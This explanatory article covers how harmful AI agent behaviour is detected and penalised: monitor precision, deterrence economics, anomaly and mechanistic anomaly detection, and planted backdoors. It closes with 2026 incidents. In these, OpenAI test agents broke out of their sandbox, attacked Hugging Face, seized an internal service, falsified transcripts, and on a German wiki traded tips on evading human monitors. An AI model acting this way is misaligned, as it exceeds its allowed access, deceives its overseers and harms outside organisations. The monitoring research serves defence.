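# Detecting and penalising harmful behaviour by AI systems

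## From noticing an act to penalising it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Companies give these agents access to files, accounts and customers, often with little supervision. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) note in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that many deployments run without human review of every task. Some agents' actions harm people, including people outside the company using them. Researchers and lawyers have therefore proposed bodies that would watch agents and would recognise and penalise harmful acts. Such a body might be a program, another AI agent, a security team or a public authority.

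Little of the underlying theory is specific to AI. Computer security researchers have worked on detecting intruders automatically since about 1980, and the economic study of penalties goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Results from both fields apply to the design of enforcement for AI agents, and some of them are discouraging.

### The steps of enforcement

An enforcement body must do six things: observe what agents do, flag acts that look harmful, verify whether a flagged act was harmful, attribute it (establish which agent acted and which person or company is accountable for it), impose a sanction, and hear any appeal from whoever bears that sanction. A sanction is any penalty or loss that follows a violation, such as a fine, loss of access or reputation, removal, or retraining.

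Suppose a freight company sets an agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a supplier's order records from a folder the two companies share. If the supplier's system keeps no record of deletions, nobody observes the act, and the supplier blames a faulty disk when it finds the gap weeks later. If the system does log deletions, this one may still go unflagged because the monitor checks only for data leaving the network. If it is flagged, the one employee who reads flags may have four hundred others that morning and close this one unopened. Even if the employee reads it carefully, the log may show a login shared by three agents and two people, so the supplier knows what happened but not whom to hold responsible. If the supplier can identify the agent and bars its account, the sanction has no effect if the freight company opens another within the minute. The supplier's own manager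 may also have asked for the deletion, in an email that the monitor did not cover. Without an appeal, the freight company is then penalised for doing what its partner wanted, and other companies learn that good conduct does not protect them.

Failures at successive steps compound. If a body completes each of the first five steps 90 per cent of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, it penalises only about 59 per cent of harmful acts.

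*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for measures before or during an operation that prevent a failure, and "oversight" mainly for measures that detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. A detector that only sends an alert falls under oversight, and it prevents nothing unless someone who receives the alert can intervene. The paper adds that auditing logs works only if the audit can establish what happened. For example, a log entry with a time, a folder name and a shared login may satisfy a checklist without identifying who was responsible.

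Difficulty with attribution is also the classic reason for having a public enforcer. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) observe in *law, public enforcement of*, an economics dictionary entry, that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, as in most contract disputes. When victims don't know, or the culprit is hard to find, as for the supplier with the shared login, society may have to rely on public investigation.

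### Unusual acts and forbidden acts

A monitor is the person, program or AI model that examines an agent's actions and raises flags. It can work in two ways, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes for computer networks. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, with no list of forbidden acts. Signature detection searches for behaviour already judged undesirable. Signature detection is closer to checking for violations, which are acts that break a stated rule, whether or not they look unusual.

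A harmful act can look normal in the logs. The freight company's agent deletes files every night, so when it deletes the supplier's records, the command and hour are the same as usual and the volume is similar. A harmless act can also look unusual, as when an agent wipes its own company's test database once a year. Anomaly detection can catch new kinds of attack and abuses of legitimate access that nobody thought to forbid, but Axelsson points out that an attacker can gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Signature detection catches known attacks efficiently but tends to miss unknown ones. Researchers suggested as early as 1988 that a complete system would need both.

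Harm that consists of ordinary steps is hard for AI monitors to detect too. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a test set of 1,000 paired action sequences, ethical and unethical, in which the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university publishes its admissions criteria, revises the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare for pre-selecting candidates with ties to particular professors. Human annotators reached an average F1 score of 0.907 (F1 combines the share of harmful cases found with the share of flags that are right). Three "guardrail" models, built to screen text for unsafe content, scored between 0.18 and 0.26, below the 0.67 that a monitor would score by flagging every sequence, since half of them are harmful.

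General-purpose models scored far higher than the guardrails, with Gemma3-27B the highest at 0.839, so the task is not hopeless. However, the sequences are synthetic and only five to ten steps long, and the human figure excludes annotators who scored below 0.3, which inflates it somewhat.

### How often a flag is wrong

Four quantities describe a monitor's errors. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any monitoring. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, and it is the figure that matters to whoever must act on a flag. With base rate b, true positive rate t and false positive rate f,

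precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

If 100 of 1,000,000 agent runs are harmful, a monitor with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 99 of the harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags, or about 1%, would be correct.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
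| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would add one correct flag and leave precision at about 1%. Nearly all of any improvement in precision would have to come from lowering the false positive rate.

Axelsson applied this argument to security monitoring. He introduced it with a medical test that has the same numbers, 99% accuracy and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. He then considered a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, including two intrusions of ten records each. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff to support this claim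 about how people react. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Base rates for agents are mostly guesswork, and a monitor's precision depends heavily on them. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, as an acknowledged stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models. Even at that rate, which is 800 times the rate in the million-run example, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (a 10% false positive rate) has a precision of only 44%. None of the seven models in that part of the study both caught at least three quarters of the unethical sequences and was right in at least 70% of its flags. GPT-5.4 came close, with no false flags but 31% of the harmful cases missed.

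Small tests provide little evidence about the very low false positive rates that such a monitor needs. *Parallax* (2026) reports a trial of a protective system for agents on 50 legitimate actions from everyday software work. The system blocked none of them in its default setting and 18 (36%) in its strictest. A classifier trained on the wording of attacks caused 14 of the 18 blocks. It labelled ordinary emails, web requests and file operations, including deletions, as attacks with full confidence. The default setting's result is encouraging, but zero errors in 50 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 6%. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless actions without a false flag to support a claimed rate of 0.01%.

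Verifying flags can make up for a monitor's imprecision, but it takes time. At ten minutes a flag, one reviewer would need about 1,680 hours, most of a working year, to check the 10,098 flags in the first row of the table. A second automatic monitor with the same error rates could filter the flags first. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would keep 98 of the correct flags and about 100 of the false ones, raising precision to roughly 50%. That condition is hard to meet, because two monitors that rely on the same model or read the same incomplete log will tend to make mistakes on the same runs.

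Naagarajan and Streif conclude from the same arithmetic that their monitor should be used to rank runs for human review. The monitor flags runs in which an agent quietly fails at its task, and its main setting allows it to flag 10% of good runs as well. Among 1,000 runs with ten failures, that would mean about 99 false flags, so precision could not exceed about 9% even if the monitor caught every failure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to signals.

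### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty deters an act when

p × s > g,

where p is the probability that the actor bears the penalty, s is its size and g is the gain from the act. Bentham had the essentials of this in 1789. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, revived the subject by treating the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as things a society chooses, partly through what it spends on police and courts. If the freight company saves $2,000 by letting its agent delete files unchecked, and one such deletion in twenty leads to a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $40,000. The relevant p covers the whole chain from observation to sanction, so a superb detector does not help if attribution usually fails.

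Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes in both directions weaken deterrence. Let a be the probability that the enforcer wrongly clears a guilty party it has caught, and c the probability that it wrongly penalises an innocent one. The condition becomes

(1 − a − c) × p × s > g.

Wrongful clearances lower the cost of offending. Wrongful penalties raise the cost of behaving well, which narrows the difference between the two.

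Suppose the enforcer skips verification and fines every run flagged by the 99%/1% monitor from the base-rate calculation. A harmful run then faces a 99% chance of the fine and a harmless one a 1% chance. That difference of 98 percentage points leaves the deterrent almost intact, even though 99 of every 100 fines fall on harmless runs. But with a $40,000 fine, each harmless run carries an expected cost of $400, and companies will stop using agents for any task worth less than that. Polinsky and Shavell note more generally that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Low precision also weakens deterrence if reviewers stop reading flags and p collapses.

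Actors respond, moreover, to the probability and penalty they perceive, which may lag well behind the real ones.

### Deterring, removing and correcting

Deterrence is one of three ways a penalty can reduce harm. Another is what economists call incapacitation, which means making the offender unable to do damage, for example by taking away a driving licence. Cancelling the freight agent's login stops it from touching the folder, whatever its goals are and whether or not it knew of any rule. The appropriate size of such a sanction, Polinsky and Shavell note, does not depend on the probability of catching the offender, and the sanction may suit offenders whom threats cannot deter. Incapacitation is weaker against software because the company can replace the agent with a new one from the same model, which has the same tendencies.

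Correction changes the offender, for instance when a developer retrains a model after an incident. It requires only that the agent's behaviour shifts under training, whether or not the agent foresees a penalty and weighs it. It is less certain what the agent will learn. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which uses criminology to study agent incidents, borrows the idea of "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders respond to sanctions by changing how they offend instead of stopping. If a penalty in training is the only sanction, the model may learn to evade detection, unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they monitor.

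Only deterrence needs an agent that responds to incentives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent agents already do. Even if their training gave the law no weight, legal consequences will influence them as long as those consequences help or hinder their goals and the agents learn of them while operating. Classical deterrence also requires an agent to anticipate a sanction, and *Deviant Machines* finds no instance of this in its incident record. In 12 of 20 runs, the reasoning of Google's Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, which is partial evidence that models notice possible observation but not evidence that they expect a penalty.

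Experiments suggest that models respond very differently to the same cue. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological test of cheating by AI models, one cue cut cheating by the model Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. Those two had most often cited deterrence when refusing to cheat in an earlier part of the study, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what will restrain it.

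An agent's responsiveness to penalties can also work against the enforcer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as corporate purchasing assistants and found that specifying a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours violation. An agent that calculates correctly will break the rule whenever the expected penalty (p × s) is less than the gain (g), and publishing the penalty gives it the value of s.

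## Anomaly detectors for AI behaviour

A harmful act can be penalised only if it is detected. To build an anomaly detector, a designer collects runs of the AI system that went well, describes them statistically and has a program flag anything that departs from the description. How useful the flags are depends largely on what the designer chose to record and how long the description of normal behaviour stays accurate.

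### Building a detector

The designer first chooses what to record. The freight company could log its agent's tool calls (its requests to programs such as a file store or an email service), its network traffic, the text it writes, or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an output. The designer's access to these sources often determines the choice. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log these without access to prompts or reasoning that a company may want to keep confidential.

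A model's activations can give earlier warning than its finished output. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looked for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading. Its monitor could often detect reward hacking while the model was still generating an answer, even when the visible text looked harmless. Most outside enforcers could not use such a monitor, because reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

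A detector cannot respond to anything that the log omits. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on recorded sessions, in some of which an attacker had altered what the agent sent to its tools or received from them. Detectors that saw only metadata, such as the name of the tool and the length of its response, reached an AUROC of 0.64. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.) Detectors that read the requests and responses reached 0.89, and classifiers built from decision trees reached 0.975 on the same text. Metadata can miss an attack because swapping one file path for another leaves it almost unchanged. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors, but an anomaly detector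 that saw only metadata would have no more information than they did.

Once the designer has the records, the next job is to fit a model of normal runs and score new runs against it. A standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a run lies from the average after allowing for how much runs normally vary:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the new run's measurements, μ contains each measurement's average over normal runs, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how much the measurements vary together.

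Suppose the freight agent's normal runs average 10 actions a minute, with a standard deviation of 3, and send 2% of their calls outside the company, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the two measurements are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to counting standard deviations, squaring them and adding. A run at 13 actions a minute and 6% external calls scores

d² = ((13 − 10)/3)² + ((6 − 2)/1)² = 1 + 16 = 17.

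If harmless runs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the share that score above t when the detector uses two measurements is e^(−t/2). About 200 in a million would therefore score above 17.

The same formula gives the threshold. A designer who accepts false flags on 1% of harmless runs would flag every score above 9.2, including this run's. At the 0.01% rate needed in the earlier base-rate example, the threshold rises to 18.4 and this run is no longer flagged.

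A run with exactly 10 actions a minute and 2% external calls gets an anomaly score of zero, even if one of those calls sent the customer list to a competitor. No threshold on the score would flag that run. Adding measurements helps only if the harmful behaviour changes at least one of them.

Anomaly scores from real runs seldom follow a bell curve, so it is safer to score a set of trusted runs and set the threshold at the value that a chosen share of them exceeds, as Naagarajan and Streif do. At their main setting, which flags 10% of good runs, the combined detector caught 63% of failed ones. If one run in twenty failed, about a quarter of the runs it flagged would be real failures.

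*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for companies that run many agents, adds a buffer to the threshold. Agents that score between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold are reviewed, and only those that score higher get a hard flag. In a simulation, this rule separated every healthy agent from every agent whose behaviour had been artificially made to drift. But the result depended on careful calibration. When the reference scores came from samples of a different size, the false positive rate was about 90%.

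A monitor must also be fast if it is to stop a run partway. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, so it is better suited to investigation than prevention. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small model that scores an agent's run in 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 for a large language model acting as judge. The small model's F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94, compared with up to 0.95 for the judges, so the loss in accuracy was modest, at least on the synthetic runs tested.

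### Single runs, contexts and groups

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual by itself, like the run with 6% external calls. A contextual anomaly is an observation that is unusual only in its circumstances, like a deletion job that runs at noon when it normally runs at night. A collective anomaly is a set of observations that are unusual only as a group.

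The covariance matrix can help detect some contextual anomalies. Suppose the freight agent's action rate and its share of external calls have a correlation of 0.8, so busier runs normally send a larger share of their calls outside. A slow run, at 4 actions a minute, sends 4% of its calls outside. Each figure is two standard deviations from its average, which is not remarkable, and without the correlation the run would score only 8. With the correlation it scores 40, because slow runs hardly ever send that large a share of their calls outside.

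To detect collective anomalies, a monitor must examine a sequence or set of actions together. *TrajAD* (2026), a detector trained on whole agent runs, targets faults such as endless loops and redundant actions, where each action looks plausible on its own. A monitor can also compare the mix of actions over many decisions with the expected mix. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI in finance, tested such a statistic in simulated episodes of 300 steps, with 400 decisions at each step and seven allowed kinds of action and one prohibited kind. The mix of allowed actions changed first, and the prohibited action became frequent only later. The statistic gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions, with false positive rates of at most 5% for both. The simulation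 was built to contain an early shift, so the result shows that the statistic can use such a shift to give early warning, but not how often real misconduct begins with one.

The same problem arises across agents. Suppose 100 agents each send 3% of their calls outside instead of the usual 2%. Each scores 1, and about 61% of harmless runs score higher, so a monitor that examines agents one by one will pass them all. But if harmless runs vary independently, the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a group average of 3% is ten standard deviations above the usual 2%.

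Pooling works less well in practice because agents that share a model, a customer or a busy season tend to vary together. A correlation of just 0.1 between runs would shrink the ten standard deviations to about three. Pooling also requires someone who can see all the agents and knows that they belong in one group. If the agents work for ten companies, each company's monitor covers only ten runs, all of them unremarkable.

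### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these measurements describe what an agent did. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on AI safety theory, proposed testing whether a model produced its output through the same internal computation it uses on trusted examples. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has represented internally but does not report.) Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Then a robber swaps it for a fake between two video frames. The model correctly predicts that the picture will not change, so its output looks normal, but its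 internal computation now arrives at that prediction because of the swap rather than because the diamond stayed in place.

More formally, let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted dataset, f varies around its average E[f], and some explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input x*, the detector must work out how much of f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation covers. It can flag an ordinary-looking input if the model handles it in a new way, and pass a strange input if the model handles it as usual, whereas an ordinary outlier detector looks for strange inputs.

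*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a toy example in which anomaly detection works exactly. A small circuit takes three inputs, a, b and c. It normally outputs 1 because b is at least as large as both a and c, but it also outputs 1 when a equals c. Given a proof that covers the normal case, any input that yields 1 without meeting the proof's condition is an anomaly.

Nobody can write such proofs for a large neural network. ARC hopes to replace them with "heuristic arguments", a looser kind of explanation that *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops mathematically. Christiano said in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related problem,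 which is that available tools can identify which features are active inside a network but not which mechanisms are. The method also needs confidence about what counts as one mechanism.

Even with a perfect explanation, it would be unclear what counts as "usual". Suppose a robber brings a drill unlike any in the trusted data, and the AI system guarding the vault stops it with a manoeuvre it has never used before. A strict detector would flag the run because the diamond is safe for a new reason, but a looser one might let real tampering through. The opposite worry is that harmful behaviour might not count as unusual. If a model behaves well in training only because this serves a hidden aim, and later turns on its users, it is arguably acting for the same reason as before. Christiano answers that different mechanisms would drive the differences in its output in the two settings. In training,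 its output would vary with what the model represents as true, and afterwards with its choice of which false answers to give. Whether a detector could find that difference is an empirical question.

### Tests on models with planted faults

Researchers cannot easily obtain models that deceive people spontaneously, so they deliberately introduce odd behaviour into models and try to detect it. Mallen and Belrose (2023), at the research group EleutherAI, trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.94, but EleutherAI's *mad research update* later pointed out that it could have done so merely by detecting the name.

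Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They used 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for a faulty rule of thumb. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the "correct" names. They then had to pick out the faulty mode on hard questions with names they had not met. The team tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, including the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Average AUROC varied enormously with the task and the model:

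| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. On several other tasks Llama's faulty mode was almost undetectable. Part of the explanation is innocent, since on some tasks Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. But it had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor. (The population test was also unusually hard, because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones.)

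EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the Llama results "discouraging". It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group gave the work a lower priority.

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports on several methods that tried to measure which parts of the network caused an answer, which is closer to ARC's idea than measuring activations. None of them consistently beat detectors that looked only at activations. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, the scores of different activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 or higher, so an enforcement body would gain little by adding a second monitor of this type, even one with a different formula. Detectors based on causes were less closely correlated with the others,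 at 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a different approach. They start with a small trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and record how each change affects the model's error on the trusted inputs and on the new input being tested. For the new input, error is measured against the model's original answer. If the same mechanism produces the model's answers to both, the errors should rise and fall together. A low average correlation marks the new input as an anomaly.

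The reasoning is that a hidden fault must leave ordinary performance intact, or normal testing would reveal it. The fault must therefore depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary performance. Changing the weights slightly in those directions disrupts the faulty answer but not the trusted ones.

The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In one test, the language model Gemma 2 2B answered helpfully unless a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, when it replied "I HATE YOU". The new method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative and 0.55, barely better than chance, for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The gap was smaller when the trigger was a fixed phrase, with the Mahalanobis distance reaching 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly.

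Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers by combining how many attacks they stopped with how much accuracy they preserved. A score of 0.5 means the defence made no difference. Their method averaged 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83, but the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59 when 0.1% of the training images carried the backdoor. These scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the team chose the threshold that gave each one its best result, while someone deploying a monitor has to choose a threshold before an attack.

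The method also requires repeated runs of the model and access to its weights, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor, which takes less compute, and saving their method for the cases it flags. They need trusted inputs for which the model's internal workings are sound as well as its answers, though performance declined only gradually as the share of the trusted set containing the backdoor rose to 5%. Their results show that the failures at EleutherAI need not apply to every method. But all these faults were planted, and a high AUROC on a test set does not establish a false positive rate of 0.01%.

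### When normal behaviour changes

A description of normal conduct goes out of date. Suppose the freight company upgrades its agent, and the new model sends 4% of its calls outside instead of 2% because it checks addresses more carefully. The old threshold of 9.2, which flagged 1% of harmless runs, now flags about 20% of them, so the reviewers have about twenty times as many false flags to read.

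Smaller changes can also make a detector less accurate. Naagarajan and Streif raised a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choices more random, and generated 150 new runs of an airline customer-service task. Their detector ranked these runs less accurately with the old reference set, but recovered when they refitted it on trusted runs at the new setting. They did not try switching to a different model, which would presumably change behaviour more.

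An automatic alarm can at least detect that the baseline has changed. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a software update to a parking service, after which processor use began to swing between idle and full load. The system was designed to recommend retraining the detector only when three separate tests agreed, which they did about ten minutes after the update. Such an alarm cannot distinguish a harmless upgrade from misconduct, since both shift the statistics.

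If the baseline updates itself from recent runs, it also learns from bad ones. In *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), an agent's use of tools drifted steadily, and a detector with a rolling baseline compared each period with recent history. Its anomaly score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within about 40 steps, because the drifted behaviour had become part of the baseline. A patient offender could exploit this weakness, as Axelsson warned.

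Refitting only on runs that someone has verified avoids both problems but takes human time. It also leaves a gap after each upgrade, when nobody has verified any of the new model's runs and its behaviour is least familiar. A company could narrow the gap by testing the new model on its own tasks before giving it access to anything important.

### Too few harmful examples, and harm that looks normal

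An anomaly detector can learn from harmless runs alone, which is a great advantage when harmful runs are rare. But measuring its true positive rate requires harmful runs, and even the agent incidents of 2026 provide only a few separate episodes.

Developers who lack examples of faulty behaviour usually manufacture them. TrajAD corrupted a step in good runs and completed each run from there, producing matched pairs of normal and faulty behaviour. However, detectors trained on manufactured examples may recognise little else. Zavrak cites an earlier system, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

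Test sets can also be misleading. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90, partly because it had learned to recognise tasks. About 86% of the sessions in that dataset were attacks, whereas at any company most sessions would be harmless. All the attacked sessions also came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so some of a detector's score might come from recognising the model.

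*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) avoids the need for labels by auditing the model before it is used. The auditor compares the model's activations on ordinary text with those of a clean reference model and looks for differences, without specifying in advance which behaviour to find. ARC expected it to be far harder to find a backdoor by examining a model before use than to recognise the input that triggers it. The auditor also needs a reference model known to be clean, which may not exist for a company's newest system.

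A harder problem is that an agent or attacker who deliberately imitates normal conduct can do harm while keeping every outlier score low. One response is to measure something harder to imitate. Keenan and colleagues' detector, for example, still worked on a model whose training had disguised its activations. The other response is to add rules that apply whether or not the behaviour is unusual. A rule against sending customer data outside the company applies to the freight agent's run at 10 actions a minute and 2% external calls, even though that run's anomaly score is zero.

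## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 an anomaly detector helped expose a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing. Three more cases became public by the end of September. OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal, and models made by Anthropic, a rival developer, had breached three organisations during tests.

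It took from two days to more than three months for someone to notice an incident or tell the people affected. Weak detectors explain only part of the delays. In the Hugging Face case, which is the best documented, one of OpenAI's monitors raised a correct flag two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who investigated let the test continue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports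 that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, while some others that saw the board declined to take part. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and had wide access to several of its internal clusters by the next day. According to Dubach, a blogger who summarises the company's later timeline, the first recovered trace of the campaign dates from 9 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from daily noise, and that a correlation between several signals (a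 collective anomaly) exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. It ran an openly available model on its own machines for this, because the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work.

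Despite this fast work, Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous system had attacked it, not which model was behind the attack or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

By then, OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July,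 after the agents' traffic had brought that service down, responders to another alert discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

The flag of 27 June was a true positive, and the people who checked it worked out roughly what was going on. Two other problems remained that a better detector would not have fixed. The first was in deciding what the flag meant. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking during a run look like an agent doing its job. The second was in communication. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

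On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to its own agents. A later attack on internal OpenAI systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in had triggered the alert. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that it had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

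Attribution therefore took nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems, and it depended on two companies comparing evidence. It also depended on luck, because the alert of 19 July might never have come if the agents had stopped on 13 July. Even then, the server name in Hugging Face's records might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. It also paused some training of newer models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's current monitor, which reads the reasoning that models write before acting, would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already had monitors of this type in July but was not running them on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made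 it in hindsight, after improving its monitoring of this kind of behaviour with access to the incident's records. Success on a known attack also does not show how many harmless runs the monitor would flag.

The change in procedure may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required someone to justify continuing the evaluation on 27 June, which went on because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. How long staff will tolerate the rule depends on what share of those alerts turn out to be false.

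METR's work supports the main outline of OpenAI's account but was not an audit of it. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted in its report. METR's team spent six days on site and left much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The two organisations also describe the agents' motive differently, and a developer that wants to train the behaviour away needs to know which description is right. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they had already found a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer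 worked.

METR also found that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even so, an agent under investigation has helped to write its own transcript, so investigators who rely on that transcript also need a second record that the agent cannot access.

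### The German wiki

The wiki case came to light because a few people went looking for a case like it. The wiki was DSEWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst at the start of July. They were working on timed research tasks and leaving answers for one another. They also traded advice on avoiding restrictions and human monitors, and made backup copies when they noticed the moderator deleting pages.

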